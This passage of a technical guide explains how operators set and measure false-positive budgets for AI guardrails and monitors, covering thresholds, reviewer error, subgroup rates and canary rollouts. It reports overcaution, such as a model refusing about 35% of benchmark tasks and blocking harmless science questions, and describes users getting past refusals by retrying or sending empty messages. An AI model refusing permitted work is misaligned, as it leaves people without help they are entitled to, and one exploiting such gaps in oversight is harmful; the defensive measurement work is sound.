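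A silent flag that goes to a reviewer doesn't inconvenience the user, but it takes up staff time. At two minutes each, 5,000 false positives a day would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers. A silent flag also prevents only the harm that someone can still act on after the answer has gone out. An operator who uses several interventions therefore needs a separate false-positive limit for each. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering phishing emails, separately controls how often legitimate emails enter each tier of action.

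*H* is much harder to estimate than *C*, especially for rare and terrible harms, and the budget is proportional to *H*, so the formula can't reliably give a budget to one decimal place. It is more useful for working out what a proposed budget implies. With the figures above, a team that proposes 1% is assuming that preventing one harm is worth interrupting at least 390 users, and its members can discuss whether they believe that.

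### The figures that others use

Similar published false-positive figures can deserve very different weight, because some are settings that researchers chose to compare guards, some are advice from companies that sell guards, and some are measured results.

| Source | Figure | Kind | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.1% | Target for setting thresholds | WildChat traffic |
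| Karne | 1% | Research setting | Harmless WildChat prompts |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 1% and 5% | Research settings | Harmless prompts |
| Splunk | Below 2% | Vendor advice | Legitimate traffic, all guards together |
| Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* | Below 2% | Vendor advice | Unspecified |
| Dynamo AI | Below 5% | Vendor advice | Unspecified |
| Anthropic | 0.4% | Measurement | Harmless tool calls by employees |
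| *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) | 0.42% | Measurement | 238 harmless test items |

Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% to compare their results with earlier work, but regard 1% as closer to what a deployed system needs. The vendors' limits are 20 to 50 times looser than Anthropic's target. Dynamo AI suggests its 5% limit for a customer-facing chatbot, to avoid low customer satisfaction. If the limit applies to requests and errors are independent, 64% of 20-request sessions would contain at least one wrongful intervention, which few customers would put up with. A 5% limit may be sensible if it applies to whole sessions, or if the bot answers only one question per visit.

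Of the two measured rates close to 0.5%, Anthropic's has much stronger support because it is based on 10,000 actions. *COGNIT-Guard* reports one false positive among 238 harmless items, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.3% at 95% confidence. A second false positive would have raised the measured rate to 0.84%. The result is encouraging, since a competing approach wrongly flagged 85 of the same items, but the sample is too small to show that the guard meets a 0.5% budget.

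### Several guards on one budget

Many services run more than one guard, and the student is stuck whichever guard blocks the question, so the budget has to cover all of them combined. Splunk warns that five guards with 90% accuracy would together block 41% of legitimate traffic. That figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, which assumes that each guard wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests and that their errors are independent.

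The simplest way to share a budget among several guards is to divide it. Five guards at 0.1% each cannot exceed 0.5% together, however their errors are related, because the combined rate is never more than the sum of their individual rates. If the guards tend to stop the same harmless requests, some of the budget goes unused. This overlap was modest in Karne's tests, where two monitors that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% together, depending on the pair.

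Adding a second guard can seem to help more than it does if the combined false-positive rate is allowed to rise. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153 of the 344 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. When Karne added WildGuard, also set to 1%, and flagged any request that either guard flagged, only 108 got through. But the pair's false-positive rate was 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone, loosened to the same rate, let through 116. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing more false positives. When Karne tightened both guards to keep their combined rate within 1%, 163 harmful requests got through, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone.

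An operator can instead combine the scores and apply one threshold to the result. Averaging the two monitors' rankings cut the number that got through to 133 within the same 1% budget. Averaging beat the best single monitor for only this pair out of 21, so each combination has to be tested. An operator who splits the budget can also split it unequally. It makes sense to shift budget towards whichever guard prevents more harm per additional false positive, until both prevent the same amount.

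In a cascade, flags at the first stage don't count against the budget, because they only trigger a second check. Auto mode's fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and would stop 8.5% of harmless actions on its own. A slower second stage, which reasons before it answers, reviews the flagged actions and clears about 95% of the harmless ones. Of 10,000 harmless actions, roughly 850 reach the second stage and 40 are blocked, so 0.4% counts against the budget.

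The extra check lowers recall, since a harmful action now gets through if either stage passes it. On Anthropic's real cases of overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the fast stage to 17% after both. The first stage should therefore flag readily. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks from red-teaming, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. The system refuses only exchanges that both stages flag, so it can refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat.

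This protection depends on the first stage being unable to intervene. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that sets two thresholds on a low-compute probe and sends items scoring between them to a language model that uses more compute. Outside that range the probe's classification is final, so a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold counts against the budget without the language model reviewing it.

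### Turning the budget into a threshold

Operators usually set the threshold by running the guard on a large set of harmless requests and sorting them by score. Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold for a budget α as the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. For a budget of 0.5%, 99.5% of the harmless requests score at or below the threshold. With 10,000 harmless requests, exactly 50 score above it.

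The threshold has to be set using the same unit as the budget. If the budget is 0.5% of sessions, the operator takes the highest score in each harmless session and sets the threshold so that 0.5% of those highest scores exceed it. This also accounts for false positives that cluster within sessions, because the sample consists of real sessions.

The threshold must be set on a sample of harmless requests large enough that more than a few score above it. With 200 requests, a 0.5% budget allows only one above the threshold, so a single odd prompt determines where the threshold goes. With 10,000 requests, the budget allows fifty, which is a reasonable number. Even then, the true rate could be between about 0.37% and 0.65% by chance, so a careful operator would aim a little below the budget.

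Anthropic used WildChat for this purpose. Strictly speaking, Anthropic's 0.1% target is a flag rate, because it includes refusals of any harmful requests in the dataset. Karne removed conversations marked as toxic before setting thresholds, so the resulting rate is closer to a false-positive rate.

Anthropic's classifiers stayed below their 0.1% limit on production traffic, as mentioned earlier, but a false-positive rate measured on a public dataset can be too high or too low. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model it was guarding. Across five detectors and four models, thresholds from Dolly produced false-positive rates above 5% on WildChat in 19 of 20 cases. For MTK, the researchers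 ruled out Dolly's small sample as the cause. Curated prompts score lower than the prompts people type into chatbots, so a threshold based on them is too low.

A threshold that is too low also inflates the guard's recall. A linear probe on Llama 3 caught an average of 88% of attacks across the twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but 68% with a threshold from ToxicChat that kept the probe within the 5% budget.

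Synthetic data can be even worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.85% of real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that one detector flagged all 120 real conversations in a sample with a threshold from one test set, but none of about 1,000 with thresholds from another. The paper attributes the second result to a high threshold and a score that barely changes during long, ordinary conversations, so the lack of false positives is not evidence that the detector could tell harmless conversations from harmful ones.

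A threshold set on real conversations from one service can also give a different false-positive rate on another. Karne's monitors, set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. The two samples differ in language, with English making up 46% of WildChat and 79% of LMSYS, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers in place of personal details. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

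One precaution is to calibrate a threshold on each of several sources and use the strictest. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text from a particular model. A threshold set to flag 1% of one model's unwatermarked text flagged up to 4.7% of human writing. Using the highest threshold from four sources kept the false-positive rate near 1% on all of them, with a modest loss of detection. The method limits false positives only on traffic that resembles one of the sources.

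The conformal calibration in *ConformalGuard* provides a mathematical guarantee on how often legitimate items trigger each action, but only if calibration items and live items are "exchangeable", meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had been shuffled together. A public dataset and next month's customers are unlikely to meet that condition. Even when it holds, the guarantee doesn't cover recall or the false-positive rate for any particular subgroup, such as pharmacology students.

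A threshold can also become outdated while the traffic stays the same, because a probe reads the activations of the model it guards, and an update to that model can shift the probe's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the actual false-positive rate by the target, so a guard that is exactly on target gets 1. It counts a guard as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positives. On ToxicChat, MTK's thresholds from Dolly produced 2.3 to 5.4 times the target false-positive rate.

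The best calibration data are the operator's own recent traffic, so storing scores during the shadow run is useful. Those requests are unlabeled, but at a budget of 0.5% this hardly matters if harm is rare. On the example service, at most 100 of the 5,000 highest scores among a million requests can come from harmful requests, so a threshold just below those 5,000 scores gives a false-positive rate between 0.49% and 0.5%. At a budget of 0.01%, only the top 100 scores are above the threshold, and all of them could be real attacks. The operator might then tighten a guard that had produced no false positives, and would discover this only if someone read the flagged requests.

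## How are false positives counted when nobody has labelled the traffic?

An operator can calculate a guard's flag rate from the log, which records every request and every flag. The false-positive rate also depends on how many of the flagged requests were harmless, which someone has to judge by reading them. A busy service has too many to read, so reviewers read a random sample and the operator scales up the result.

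### From a sample of flags to a rate

The estimate is

false-positive rate = flagged items × share of reviewed flags judged harmless ÷ harmless items

Suppose a guard in shadow mode flags 6,000 of one million requests. Reviewers read 600 of those, chosen at random, and judge 540 (90%) harmless. If the same share holds for all 6,000, the guard produced about 5,400 false positives, or 0.54% of all requests.

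Strictly, the operator should divide false positives by the number of harmless requests, which nobody knows exactly. Dividing by all requests instead makes little difference. The sample implies about 600 correct flags, and even if the guard missed nine harmful requests for each one it caught, the false-positive rate would be 0.543% instead of 0.540%. When harm is this rare, the flag rate (0.6% here) is approximately an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

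With 600 reviewed flags, the 95% interval for the harmless share runs from about 87.6% to 92.4%, which puts the false-positive rate between roughly 0.53% and 0.55%, so the guard seems to be just over a 0.5% limit. The interval is this narrow only if reviewers draw individual flags at random. Reading ten flags from each of 60 sessions is quicker, but flags from one session tend to be alike. If the ten flags in each session were identical, the sample would give only as much information as 60 randomly drawn flags, and the interval for the false-positive rate would widen to about 0.49% to 0.59%, which includes the limit.

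### When the reviewers are wrong

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, and reading more flags doesn't remove those mistakes. In the example, sampling error is about 14 of the 600 flags. If reviewers wrongly mark 20 harmless requests as harmful and make no mistakes the other way, they undercount false positives by 20, which is more than the sampling error.

If reviewers call a share *a* of the harmless flags harmful, and a share *b* of the harmful flags harmless, then

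true harmless share = (observed harmless share − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

The same 540 verdicts out of 600 can therefore mean quite different things:

| Reviewers' mistakes | False positives among 6,000 flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,400 | 0.54% |
| 5% of harmless flags judged harmful | 5,684 | 0.57% |
| 10% of harmless flags judged harmful | 6,000 | 0.60% |
| 10% of harmful flags judged harmless | 5,333 | 0.53% |
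| 50% of harmful flags judged harmless | 4,800 | 0.48% |

Reviewers' mistakes about harmless flags affect the measured false-positive rate more than mistakes about harmful ones, because there are many more harmless flags. Overly suspicious reviewers make a guard look better than it is by marking harmless flags as harmful. Lenient reviewers make it look worse, but even if they marked 40% of the harmful flags as harmless, a guard exactly at the limit would appear to have a rate of 0.54%.

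Reviewer error rates of 10% are realistic for some kinds of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had annotators use detailed written rules to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Three annotators disagreed on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for non-violent crime. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one is in the minority, so each annotator departed from the majority on non-violent crime about 10% of the time on average. Reviewers who erred that often in both directions would judge only 540 of 600 flags harmless even if all 600 were false positives.

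An operator can estimate *a* and *b* by having experts recheck a random subset, but the correction is still uncertain. If reviewers got five of 100 harmless flags wrong, their true error rate could be from 1.6% to 11.3%, which would put the corrected false-positive rate between 0.55% and 0.60%. The recheck is worth doing only if the flag rate exceeds the budget and the estimated false-positive rate is close to the budget.

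### Which requests count as harmless

Reviewers sometimes disagree about which rules to apply. Anthropic describes false positives of its biology classifiers as cases where they "fire on out-of-scope content", so the count depends on how the company defines the scope. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and said the classifiers would keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. If the pharmacology student's question about venom falls inside that margin, a reviewer who checks it against the guard's instructions will mark the block as correct, while one who asks whether the question was harmless will mark it as a false positive. A budget meant to protect harmless users should count the block as a false positive, even if the operator intended it.

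Berlin and Swanda measured how much the wording of a category affects its labels. They had one model, GPT-5.4, label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions, including published ones from OpenAI and Meta. For non-violent crime, a broad category that runs from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, labels from different sources disagreed on 21% to 59% of conversations. They disagreed on at most 2% for hate speech, which is easier to define in a sentence.

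Berlin and Swanda's remedy is a long rulebook for each category, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines and includes required elements, decision rules and worked examples. Models from different vendors label the same conversations, and where they disagree, an AI tool looks for the ambiguous passage and drafts a correction for a person to accept or reject. On WildChat conversations, pairs of models given one-paragraph definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the constitutions, pairs of the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. Much of the gain came from explicitly excluding content that is easy to mistake for harm, such as fiction with no real target and security questions with both defensive and offensive uses.

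The constitutions also separate harmful intent from harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the response is not. Flagging the request is a true positive for an input guard, while flagging the refusal is a false positive for an output guard. Reviewers who give each conversation a single label will miscount one of the two.

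Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. If a rulebook wrongly banned every question about venom, all the models might agree on the wrong label.

### Human reviewers and model judges

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the human annotators and most of the models disagreed about intent. Some annotators had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. In a review of a guard against non-violent crime, this would inflate the false-positive count. Annotators also marked conversations as harmful because of alarming words, such as death threats with no identifiable target. This would hide false positives, because the same words may well have set off the guard.

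A stronger model can review far more flags than people can, and it applies the current rules to each one. Three models with the same constitution disagreed on 8.4% of the non-violent crime cases, while the three people disagreed on 30.1%. But Berlin and Swanda warn that models from one family share biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A judge model from the same family as the guard may repeat the guard's mistakes and confirm its false positives as correct flags. Using a judge from another vendor reduces this risk, but people still need to check a sample of its labels.

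The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. If an operator used such a judge to grade a guard without checking its labels, many false positives would be counted as correct flags. Staff also need to read a random sample of the transcripts the judge didn't flag, to find what it misses.

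### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

Sometimes the reference standard is another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that prompts Claude to assess each conversation just after it has responded. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, and according to Business Today the system doesn't block anything.

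Zhang and colleagues compared the system with a stronger classifier, a model prompted to look for harm. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations which that classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% are therefore shares of conversations that another classifier flagged, not of conversations that people judged harmful. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), leaves out this qualification and reports the 78% as a share of potential violations.

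Zhang and colleagues' summary doesn't give a denominator for the 1% false-positive rate. By the usual definition, it would mean that self-assessment flagged 1% of the conversations that the stronger classifier passed. Harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught would then count as false positives, and harmless ones that both systems flagged would count as true positives. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the stronger classifier may well miss some harm.

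Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and, if its 1% false-positive rate follows the usual definition, about 9,990 others. Only 7% of self-assessment's flags would then match the stronger classifier's. That level of agreement is tolerable for a system that ranks conversations for later review. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. If every flag blocked a user, a 1% false-positive rate would be twice a budget of 0.5% of conversations.

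凤凰网 also reports that, across four model sizes, recall at the same 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced the training labels. If a similar model produced the test labels, larger models may have scored better partly because they imitate its labelling more closely. Human labels would help to distinguish imitation from better detection.

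### Estimating errors from inside the guard

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate a guard's error rates without labelling live traffic. They train small probes on the guard's internal state to predict the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which are wrong only if the guard missed something harmful, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, which are wrong only if the guard flagged something harmless. Separate probes matched the policy more closely than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

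The operator can estimate the share of flags that are false positives by averaging the error probability across flagged items, instead of having reviewers read requests. If that average were 0.9 for the 6,000 flags in the example, the estimate would be 5,400 false positives.

The method still needs labelled examples for training, and the estimate holds only while the probes remain calibrated to current traffic. It also needs access to the guard's internal state, which an operator who rents a guard from a vendor may not have. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano to apply the policy, and its labels matched human ones on about 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.838 and 0.766 respectively. If the remaining 7% or 8% of disagreements were mostly in one direction, the resulting bias would be much larger than the sampling error in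 the worked example. Both datasets consist of single English exchanges collected for safety research, so harm is much more common in them than in ordinary traffic.

The same probes can correct the guard by reversing any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. Across three guards and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guards had missed. But the change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0, so an operator with a 0.5% budget would have to measure false positives again before using the corrected guard.

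Sandoval and Topcu also used the probes to watch for changes in traffic. They gradually mixed new kinds of harm into the stream, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically once the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. A guard's block rate can fail to show such a change, because it doesn't count harm that gets past the guard. There is less evidence on rising false positives, because the ten campaigns mostly produced missed harm and only two specially constructed ones tested the opposite error.

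### User reports and over-refusal tests

Users know what they were trying to do, so their complaints can reveal faults that no reviewer thought to look for. But complaints can't be used to calculate the false-positive rate, because many users with harmless requests rephrase or leave without reporting the block, and people whose harmful requests were rightly blocked can also appeal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* discusses one false positive on Fable 5, which shows that such errors happen but not how often.

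Users also don't report interventions that are hidden from them. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through some tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response.

Over-refusal test sets avoid the labelling problem because their prompts are harmless by design. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts generated by language models. Both concentrate on requests likely to confuse a guard, so the share flagged is usually much higher than on live traffic and can't be used in the estimator. XSTest is also too small to verify a 0.5% limit. A guard that flagged none of its 250 safe prompts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.5% on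 prompts of that kind.

These sets are more useful for comparing two versions of a guard. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and a developer can tune a guard to pass a public test without improving it elsewhere. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends testing whether a model rejects harmless requests as well as whether it complies with harmful ones. The company also warns that single-prompt tests can miss problems that develop over a conversation.

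A company can build a private test set from its own traffic. In *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, Mola, Guo and Potts describe how the monitoring company Datadog combined simulated attacks with anonymised records from its internal agents. In one test, the guard flagged a request for help with maths because it classified Python code in the model's explanation as an attack. Engineers adjusted the classifier, which Datadog says fixed the error without losing recall. Customers' traffic may still contain harmless patterns that Datadog's own agents never produce.

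### When reviewers may not read the requests

Contracts often prevent an operator from reading customers' conversations. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a monitoring service that Anthropic opened to eligible businesses in November 2026. The customer keeps the conversations in its own storage, and Anthropic sees only monitoring metadata. When the system flags a risk, the customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back. That team knows what is normal for its business, but teams at different companies may apply different standards, and Anthropic can't reread the transcripts to check.

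Flags that reviewers cannot read can leave the result undecided. Suppose half of the 6,000 flags in the example come from customers whose conversations nobody may review. If 90% of the readable half are harmless, there are 2,700 known false positives and up to 3,000 more, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.27% to 0.57%. Assuming the unreadable half resembles the readable half gives 0.54% again, but customers with strict privacy terms may well do different work.

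A model could review flagged conversations and report only totals. In Anthropic Insights, a research tool from Anthropic, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. Anthropic says the tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. An operator could use a similar tool to ask whether each flagged request was harmless, but nobody can measure how often the model is wrong if no person may read any of the requests.

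Retention rules also affect who appears in the sample. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention requirement would have exposed its private test questions. Other users with confidential work may also decline, and any estimate will then omit their requests.

### Different rates for different groups

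An acceptable average false-positive rate can hide a high rate among specialists. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1,000 of a million harmless requests, the average rate is 0.1%. But if biologists sent 5,000 of those million requests and 500 of theirs were flagged, their rate is 10%.

Refusal rates can be high on specialist work. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The 35% is a rate per task, and each task can involve many requests. If a task took 50 requests and errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.9% per request would produce that result. But a scientist whose work resembled those tasks would still be unable to use the intended model for about a third of it.

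A random sample of 600 flags may include very few from a small group, so the operator has to sample that group more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Berlin and Swanda did this with harmful content, which is rare in ordinary conversations. They included extra suspected cases and then reweighted the results to match the original traffic.

Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 flags come from security engineers, and reviewers read 300 of these and 300 of the other 5,400. They judge 285 of the engineers' flags harmless (95%) and 255 of the others (85%). Pooling the results gives 540 harmless flags out of 600, as before, and an estimate of 5,400 false positives. Weighting each group's rate by its number of flags gives 570 plus 4,590, or 5,160 false positives, 0.52% of traffic. If the engineers sent 10,000 of the million requests, their false-positive rate is about 5.7%, while everyone else's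 is 0.46%, which is within the limit.

Splitting by customer works the same way, and the operator usually knows which account sent each request. Splitting by subject is harder because somebody has to classify the unflagged requests too, to get a total for each subject. Small groups also take longer to measure. Ten false positives in 2,000 harmless requests is a measured rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%.

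Roughly half of WildChat is in languages other than English, so a team that reads only English would have to skip many of the flags on similar traffic. If it leaves them out of the count, it assumes that the guard is as accurate in Vietnamese or Arabic as in English. A model judge can read those flags, but it may be weak in the same languages as the guard is. The operator needs fluent speakers to check a sample in each major language, and should record those flags as unresolved until then.

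## How should live traffic be split, and how large must the canary be?

Before a canary starts, the operator must decide how to split requests between the new guard and the control, and how many requests the new guard must handle before its measured false-positive rate is reliable. Both decisions are harder because one person can send many requests.

### Request, session, user or organisation

The simplest split assigns each request at random. According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), web services often do this when they cannot track their users. Suppose the canary takes 1% of requests and the new guard blocks the pharmacology student's question about venom. If the student retries, the request has a 99% chance of reaching the control, which answers it. The log then shows one false positive and a user who carried on, but once the guard covers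 all traffic, the retry would probably fail too. During the canary, an attacker can also get past the guard by retrying.

Google warns that canaries in general can leak this way, because the canary's response can change a client's next request, which may then land on the control and alter its behaviour. With a guard, the leak could be large. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people did in public chat logs after a model refused them. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model answer again, and it often then gave what it had refused. Of the rest, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. That group was unusually persistent, since empty messages made up at most 5.5% of follow-ups in any other group.

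Splitting by request also exposes far more than 1% of people to the new guardrail, even if it checks only 1% of requests. Someone who sends 20 requests has an 18% chance of having at least one checked, and someone who sends 600 in a month is almost certain to.

Splitting by session keeps each conversation in one group. But blocked users often start a new conversation, and Anthropic lists clearing the history as one remedy developers can use after a refusal. With a 1% canary, the new session has a 99% chance of landing in the control group.

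Splitting by user prevents this. Operators usually do it with a stable hash, a function that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The operator joins the account number to the name of the canary, hashes the result and keeps the last four digits, which gives a number from 0 to 9,999. Accounts whose hashed number is below 100 form a 1% canary. Raising the cut-off to 500 widens the canary to 5% and keeps everyone from the first 1%. The next guard gets a new canary name, which reshuffles the accounts so that the same people don't bear the faults of every release.

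Hashing a user's identifier keeps them in the same group only as long as the identifier stays the same. An operator can recognise logged-out users only by a cookie, which they can delete, or a network address, which a whole university may share. An attacker can open several accounts and use whichever one falls in the control group.

Business customers often need a split by organisation, because colleagues under one contract must have the same features. The customer's support desk also doesn't have to explain why a prompt works for one employee and not another. But there are few organisations, and they differ greatly in size. If a service has 1,000 business customers, a 1% canary contains ten, and one pharmaceutical company among them could determine the result.

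The false-positive budget also limits the choice of assignment unit. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, point out that the unit of assignment cannot be smaller than the unit of analysis. If the budget caps the share of users who are wrongly blocked, the operator cannot split traffic by request, because that would put the same user in both groups. An operator can assign by user and still count requests, which is the sensible default for most chatbots.

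### Comparing the canary with a control

Davidovič and Beyer describe Google's Canary Analysis Service, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and never alters the systems it measures. A separate release tool applies the change to part of a system, then sends the service a time range and lists of the canary and control processes. The service fetches the same measurements for both groups, such as the crash rate, and runs a statistical test on each pair. Each test passes or fails, and one failure is normally enough to fail the release. The release tool then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. The service doesn't send a confidence score, because the release tool would then need its own rules for acting on it.

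The control runs at the same time as the canary because usage changes from hour to hour. Google advises against comparing a service before and after a release, since a Monday release would mean comparing a working day with a weekend. For the student's chatbot, a guard released in exam week could appear to double the blocks on pharmacology questions when students had only asked twice as many. Monitoring also has to measure the canary and control separately. If a guard on 1% of traffic wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, ten times the limit, the false-positive rate for the whole service rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

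Google's system needs as little as five minutes of data, which may be plenty for a crash rate but doesn't carry over well to guards. In five minutes, a 1% canary on a service with a million requests a day handles about 35 requests. A guard with a false-positive rate exactly at a 0.5% limit would make a mistake in about one such period out of six.

The system also tests only whether the canary is worse than the control, but a false-positive budget is an absolute limit. If the budget is 0.5% of harmless requests, a new guard that wrongly blocks 0.05% is well within it, even if the old guard blocked only 0.01%. Replacing a guard that wrongly blocks 2% with one that blocks 1.5% is an improvement, but the new rate is still three times the budget. An operator therefore needs to check the canary's own rate against the limit, and to use the control for questions such as whether the guard caused a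 rise in complaints. Google likewise recommends absolute measures alongside the comparison, because canary and control can get worse together.

### Who belongs in the first percent

The canary's false-positive rate predicts the rate after promotion only if its users resemble everyone else. In the earlier example, 2% of harmless requests concern pharmacology, and the guard flags 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 0.5% overall. A canary with no pharmacology requests would show 0.1%, and one with twice the usual share would show 0.9%. An operator who starts with a single region, or only with free accounts, can easily get either result.

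Random assignment removes the bias, but the mix of users in the canary can still differ by chance from the mix in the whole service. If 50,000 people use the service, a 1% canary contains 500 of them, including ten pharmacologists on average, though it could easily include anywhere from four to 16. If each pharmacologist sends as many requests as any other user, this variation alone could put the measured rate anywhere between about 0.26% and 0.74%. If the operator knows which accounts belong to specialists, it can draw 1% from each group separately so that the canary's mix matches that of the whole service.

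A new guard should be tried on staff or volunteers first when a fault could be severe, for instance if the guard can stop an agent halfway through a job, or when nobody has yet tried the refusal message, the appeal form or the rollback. Staff report problems quickly and can explain what they were trying to do. But both groups are a poor guide to the false-positive rate, because programmers at an AI company don't ask what hospital pharmacists ask, and people who volunteer for trials tend to be enthusiasts. Kireyev warns that the users in his two chat collections also lean towards enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying his figures to consumer products.

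Volunteers are more useful when they come from the group that the guard is most likely to hurt. Fifty biologists who agree to use the new guard for a week will show more about how it handles biology questions than a random 1% of the public will. Their results have to stay out of the overall estimate.

### How many harmless requests a 0.5% limit needs

If a guard handles 600 harmless requests without a false positive, the operator can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 0.5%. A guard with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would produce no false positives in 600 requests only about 5% of the time (0.995^600). When there are no false positives, dividing three by the number of requests gives the approximate 95% upper bound.

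This test is quick but harsh, because one false positive fails it. A guard with a true rate of 0.3%, comfortably within the budget, would fail it five times out of six. A fairer test allows some false positives and needs more requests. If *L* is the limit and *r* the guard's true rate, the number of harmless requests needed is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 0.84 × √(*r*(1 − *r*))]² ÷ (*L* − *r*)²

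The 1.645 sets the risk of a wrong pass at 5% for a guard whose true rate is exactly at the limit. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that a guard with true rate *r* passes. With a limit of 0.5%, the formula gives about 6,600 requests if the true rate is 0.3%, about 28,600 if it is 0.4%, and about 119,000 if it is 0.45%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the sample.

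The table converts these into time for a canary that receives 1% of a million daily requests, or 10,000 a day. The last row allows for users who send several requests each, an adjustment explained under the next heading.

| Case | Harmless requests needed | Time at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No false positives at all | 600 | About an hour and a half |
| True rate 0.3% | 6,600 | 16 hours |
| True rate 0.4% | 28,600 | 2.9 days |
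| True rate 0.4%, ten related requests per user | 106,000 | 10.6 days |

In the 28,600-request test, the guard passes with up to 123 false positives. Reviewers would read little more than a hundred flags, so the test's duration depends on traffic rather than review time. The figures also assume that the operator checks the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Checking every day and stopping at the first good result makes a wrong pass more likely.

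### When one user sends many requests

The formula treats every request as independent, but false positives cluster by user, so ten requests from one person contain less information than ten from ten people. Deng and colleagues give the standard correction, by which the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of requests per user and ρ is the within-user correlation. It is zero if a user's requests are no more alike than anyone else's, and one if the guard always treats all of a user's requests the same way. With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 28,600 requests become about 106,000. An operator who ignored the correction and stopped at 28,600 would pass a guard exactly at the limit about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

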